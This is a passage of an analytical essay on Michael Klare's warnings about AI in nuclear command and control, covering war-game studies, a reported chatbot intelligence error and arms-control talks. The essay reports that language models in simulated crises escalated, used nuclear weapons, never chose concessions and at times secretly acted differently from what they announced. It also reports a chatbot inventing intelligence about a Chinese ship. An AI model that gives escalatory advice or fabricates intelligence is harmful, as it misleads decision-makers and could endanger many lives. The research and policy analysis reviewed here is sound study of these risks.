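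Klare returns to the more careful argument in his March 2026 article, "AI Goes to War." He expects AI to help intercept enemy missiles and to generate possible American responses, from limited strikes to full retaliation. He worries that it will misjudge the attack or propose responses that are too aggressive.

He also reports that modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion over ten years, twice the Congressional Budget Office estimate of $77 billion that he cited in 2020. The estimates cover different decades and the whole system, so the increase doesn't measure spending on AI. In 2020 Klare acknowledged that neither the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review nor its budget documents listed more automation as a specific objective. By 2026 he was writing that, as far as unclassified sources could show, AI was going into every part of NC3.

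Language models changed the argument between those two dates. The software described in *'Skynet' Revisited* might misclassify a sensor reading. A language model can also make up a fact and explain it fluently. Klare added this error, known as hallucination, to his list of dangers in 2023. Analysts can use a language model without waiting for a project the size of JADC2. Researchers can also now test some of Klare's fears by running the models through simulated crises.

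### Language models in war games

Klare wrote in 2026 that Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama had all favored escalation in war games, "including the precipitous use of nuclear weapons." He didn't name the tests, but *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with the same families of models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiations to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

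The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. All of them escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant tendency to de-escalate. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4-Base used them in about 7%. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them.

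Klare's claim was therefore only half right about these models. All of them escalated to some degree, but not all used nuclear weapons, since Claude abstained and ChatGPT's record depended on the version. The scoring also makes escalation easy to find. A peaceful action subtracts 2 points, military posturing adds 4 and a nuclear attack adds 60, so a country that made one peaceful gesture for every show of force would still count as escalating. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn that different prompts could make the models more or less aggressive.

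Experiments from February 2026 by Payne, a professor at King's College London, give Klare stronger support. Payne used newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in all.

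| Share of games in which the model... | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| reached at least the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened a choice that was already extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged up to complete surrender. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, which is the pattern required for a flash war.

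Time limits made GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, its output expressed doubt, as Petrov did, that time pressure might be biasing it toward "worst-case interpretations." It still chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn.

This resembles Klare's argument about speed, but the deadlines in the games set the turn on which a losing side would lose for good, and did not give the model less time to think. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. The games suggest that a model facing final defeat may gamble on nuclear weapons, which is closer to Klare's fear about a losing side in a war over Taiwan.

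In both experiments, the models made the decisions themselves, in fictional worlds where no one would die. Klare expects software to advise a person, which neither experiment tested. Neither included human players for comparison. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and Payne reports that it found the models significantly more aggressive.

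Researchers widened the testing in August 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English and examines whether using another language can make models more restrained. If the wording or language of a question can change the advice, commanders have one more reason not to rely on a single answer.

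### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described a real-world mistake in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published in September 2026. That spring, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot's answer, which combined public information with classified intercepts, wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.

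Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that officials stopped the operation after taking a closer look at the intelligence, when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. It isn't clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

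The incident involved two of the failure modes Klare describes. The software made an error, and automation bias probably helped the error spread, since the analyst accepted its answer and commanders trusted a report that looked like any other. The incident did not involve a flash war or, as far as anyone has reported, deception by an enemy, and it did not require the vast network that Klare had been warning about since 2020.

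People caught the mistake because a ship moves slowly enough to give them time to look again. Officials with five minutes to respond to a missile might not have done so. The people who caught it were also partly lucky. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no joint guidelines for catching them.

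One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war." Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to answer the boarding with force and both governments to keep escalating. A diplomatic crisis was much more likely. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection found none, and the two governments quarreled bitterly but did not go to war.

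The Iran war also raised questions about Maven, Palantir's targeting system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

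Shanahan, who once ran Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to do the work, and the military needs those same people to check the software's output.

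## What limits does he propose, and how far have governments adopted them?

In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, Klare (2020) calls for a "framework strategy," a set of separate measures that would all make it harder for a conventional war to turn nuclear by accident. He doesn't think a single treaty could cover drones, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and command software, because they are too varied and complex and because governments can count missiles far more easily than they can monitor code.

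When Klare wrote, most efforts to control military AI aimed to protect civilians and make the software reliable. He valued this work but pointed out that none of it dealt with nuclear escalation. By his standard, the risk of escalation makes a drone near a missile submarine a more urgent problem than one over a city.

His strategy has five steps, which run from the easiest to the most demanding:

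| Step | What it involves | Example from Klare |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness-building | Teaching officials and the public about the dangers | The German Foreign Ministry's conferences on new weapons technology in 2019, 2020 and 2021 |
| Track 2 and Track 1.5 diplomacy | Unofficial meetings of experts from rival countries (Track 2), which people with government ties may later join (Track 1.5) | A 2019 meeting on hypersonic missiles held by Pugwash, an international scientists' organization |
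| Unilateral and joint initiatives | Restraint by one government or a group of them, in the hope that rivals will follow | Separating nuclear from conventional command systems, as Acton recommends |
| Strategic stability talks | Official talks about each side's fears, with small projects to build trust | A common dictionary of terms |
| Bilateral and multilateral arrangements | Nonbinding pledges at first, then treaties | A joint promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's NC3 |

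In 2020 Klare placed official talks ahead of unilateral measures and hoped that the incoming Biden administration would revive the talks. He put unilateral measures first when he revised the plan in 2023, after Russia had invaded Ukraine and Biden had suspended the American dialogue with Moscow.

If the major powers were ready for binding agreements, Klare would give priority to:

- a ban on cyberattacks and missile strikes against another state's nuclear command systems;
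- measures to prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from attacking missile submarines, mobile launchers and other forces meant for retaliation;
- strict limits on software that can "inform or initiate major battlefield decisions," with humans in ultimate control.

He also wants humans to keep control of any nuclear launch and Congress to hold hearings on the most destabilizing technologies. Hearings could make officials explain in public what the software in NC3 does, though they would not bind the Pentagon.

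Awareness of the risks has grown. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. But that September, Kimball wrote for the Arms Control Association that political, diplomatic and legislative responses were still "failing to keep pace."

Unilateral restraint has made less progress. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, but Klare complained that its 2022 plan for carrying them out mostly repeated them. The Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction from Acton's proposal. Adm. Chas Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2022 that the conventional and nuclear command systems "have to be overlapped to a great extent."

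### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which countries can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. The most recent protocol dates from 2003.

Klare (2023) reported in *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* that the United States, Britain and many of their allies wanted voluntary codes of conduct, while Austria, most Latin American countries and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted a legally binding ban or strict limits. At a CCW meeting in March 2023, the United States and four allies argued that autonomous weapons should count as lawful if the states using them took effective measures to obey humanitarian law. Austria and others replied that the risk to civilians was unavoidable.

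Klare expected a stalemate, which would give developers time to improve and sell the weapons. He suggested that supporters of a treaty might turn to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted on October 29, 2026 for a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained. But the resolution asked the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to hold the negotiations, which returned the matter to a forum where the United States and Russia each have a veto.

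The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had drafted a plan for 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The final text was much weaker. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the bargaining from the viewpoint of Lex International, a group that favors a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on the last morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

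Countries at the UN talks agreed to develop some kind of accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The pessimistic view seems more accurate, because the United States and Russia gave up very little and either can still block a binding result.

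Supporters could now write a treaty outside the CCW. It might protect civilians in wars between countries that joined, but it would not bind the United States or Russia if they stayed out. Klare's fears of nuclear escalation are largely about those two countries and China.

Even a treaty that they all signed might do little to prevent nuclear war, because the Geneva talks are about humanitarian law, and attacks on radars and submarines can comply with that law. Klare recognized this in 2023, writing that the campaign against the weapons had addressed "only one aspect of the larger problem." None of the drafts Løvold describes includes anything like Klare's proposal to protect retaliatory forces from swarms.

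### Human control of nuclear launch

Governments have gone furthest on human control of nuclear launch. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Peru and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this "a good place to start." According to The Edge Singapore, he explained that neither country had seemed about to hand the decision to AI.

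The two leaders had thus ruled out something that neither was planning to do. The statement still has some value. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had urged American leaders to make such a commitment and seek the same from Russia and China, and Klare supported the idea. The statement would also make it awkward for a later president to adopt the automated retaliation that Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

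Little happened for the next year and a half. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) noted in May that China had raised AI as a subject for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in October 2025, but that no further discussions had followed. It urged Trump to reaffirm human control and let experts work on the details. That month, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two leaders could at least compare their fears about AI and nuclear escalation. Their May summit produced a proposal for a dialogue on AI risks, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety.

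Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen in November, had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Bessent's wording is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and would apply to every drone. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

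How much the agreement changes depends largely on what "involved" means. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible if "involved" is as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive, but then the agreement may change very little.

### Talks among the three powers

In 2023 Klare wrote that American, Russian and Chinese officials were "barely speaking to one another" about strategic nuclear matters. The United States and Russia had agreed in September 2021 to form a working group that might have discussed emerging technologies, but it had never met. He hoped the two countries would resume talks in time to replace New START, the last treaty limiting the size of their nuclear arsenals.

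The United States and Russia did not replace New START. The treaty expired in 2026, as Kimball noted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He warned that both countries might now enlarge their arsenals for the first time in decades. New START did not limit AI, but its loss could worsen the danger Klare describes. A government that sees its rival's arsenal growing has more reason to fear a surprise attack, and so more reason to want software intended to give faster warning.

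In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They made no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). Klare had asked for talks among these three countries, and the promise is an improvement on the situation he described in 2023.

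Klare expected experts and officials to develop a common understanding first, which would prepare the way for agreements between leaders. Instead, leaders endorsed human control before their governments had agreed on what it meant. This is understandable, since leaders give up almost nothing by endorsing a general principle, while a definition might rule out a weapon the military wants.

*Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos, 2023), a companion to Klare's report, sorts the measures by how soon governments could achieve them. Definitions, norms, unilateral declarations and confidence-building measures might take up to five years, and formal arrangements ten years or more. Bugos's near-term measures also include crisis communications, which Klare's five steps leave out. A reliable communication line between Washington and Beijing would have been useful if American forces had boarded the Chinese ship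 because of a chatbot's mistake.

### Verification and cheating

Any limit on software is hard to verify, and Klare acknowledges that inspectors cannot currently detect cyberweapons. He still recommends a pledge against cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, relying on Acton's argument that it would be "enforceable" because each country could detect an intrusion and retaliate.

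This is too optimistic. Bugos observes that detecting an intruder reveals little about what the intruder wants. A spy copying files may look much like a saboteur preparing to shut the system down. Retaliating in kind would also mean attacking the other side's nuclear command system, probably during a crisis, which is what the pledge is meant to prevent.

The pledge could still help in peacetime by giving military hackers a reason to stay out of those networks. Acton also wants each government to adopt internal safeguards against launching such an attack by mistake, which would help even if nobody else could verify them. As reported, the agreements that Washington, Beijing and Moscow announced in November do not include the pledge.

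*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Scharre co-wrote, suggests ways around the problem. Governments could allow intrusive inspections, restrict computing hardware, or regulate features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, payload or behavior. The article concludes that limits on military AI would be difficult but might be feasible in some cases.

Klare's proposals differ widely in how easy they would be to verify. Other countries could sometimes see whether drones were gathering near a missile submarine base, though underwater drones would be harder to track. They could not see what software a nuclear headquarters was using. To verify that, an inspector would have to examine some of the most secret code a government owns, and might learn how to attack it.

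Klare's wording of the limit on decision software is also too broad, because almost any modern intelligence program can "inform" a major battlefield decision. A narrower rule would bar software from raising the alert level of nuclear forces without a person's approval. Compliance would be just as hard to verify, but the rule would be easier for governments to accept and for their officers to follow.

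The danger of cheating also varies. A country that secretly removed human control from its drones might gain a decisive advantage in speed. One that secretly let a computer launch its nuclear missiles would risk starting a nuclear war by accident, and the secret system would not deter anyone. A government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might still be tempted, but even the Soviet Perimeter system left the launch to officers. A pledge of human control over nuclear weapons can therefore survive with little verification, while a similar pledge about drones probably cannot.

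Some analysts would not attempt formal limits. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US-China dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical advice. After a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, they recommend sending senior officials together with technical experts. Klare would welcome such exchanges to build trust, but they would not restrict what either military builds.

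### Is a human in the loop enough?

Under the 2024 statement, a computer could report an attack and list possible responses, as long as the president chose among them. If automation bias is as strong as Klare fears, the president might simply approve the first item. Kimball calls the principle of a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient." He writes that governments have not agreed on how to define it and that the nuclear powers have not held sustained discussions on how to put it into practice.

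American nuclear forces are using more AI. In his July remarks, Kimball quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who had said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to analyze vast streams of data. The 2024 statement does not forbid these uses.

Klare saw the problem early, so he wants limits on decision software as well as on launch. He also discusses safeguards that would interrupt automated escalation. Scharre compares them to the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too fast. A military version would stop the software before any extreme step until a human gave authenticated approval. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called such devices "tripwires," and Kimball's "automated 'firebreaks'" are similar. These safeguards could stop a flash war between machines, but could not help a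 president whom the software had already misinformed.

Kimball goes further than Klare on nuclear policy. He wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Klare's framework includes neither proposal, even though his scenarios depend on leaders who feel they must launch quickly or lose their weapons.

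The sole-purpose pledge would be hard to obtain. Klare reports that the 2018 US nuclear review called for new warheads to use against an overwhelming conventional attack, and that Russia and China are developing similar weapons.

Giving up prompt retaliation is more promising. It would give leaders time to catch a mistake from software, a faulty sensor or a tired officer, and nobody would need to inspect any code. A country that did this alone would still be safer from its own false alarms, but it would risk losing its land-based missiles in a real attack. It would therefore have to trust that its submarines could survive and retaliate. Klare's proposal to protect submarines from swarms of drones would make that trust easier to justify.
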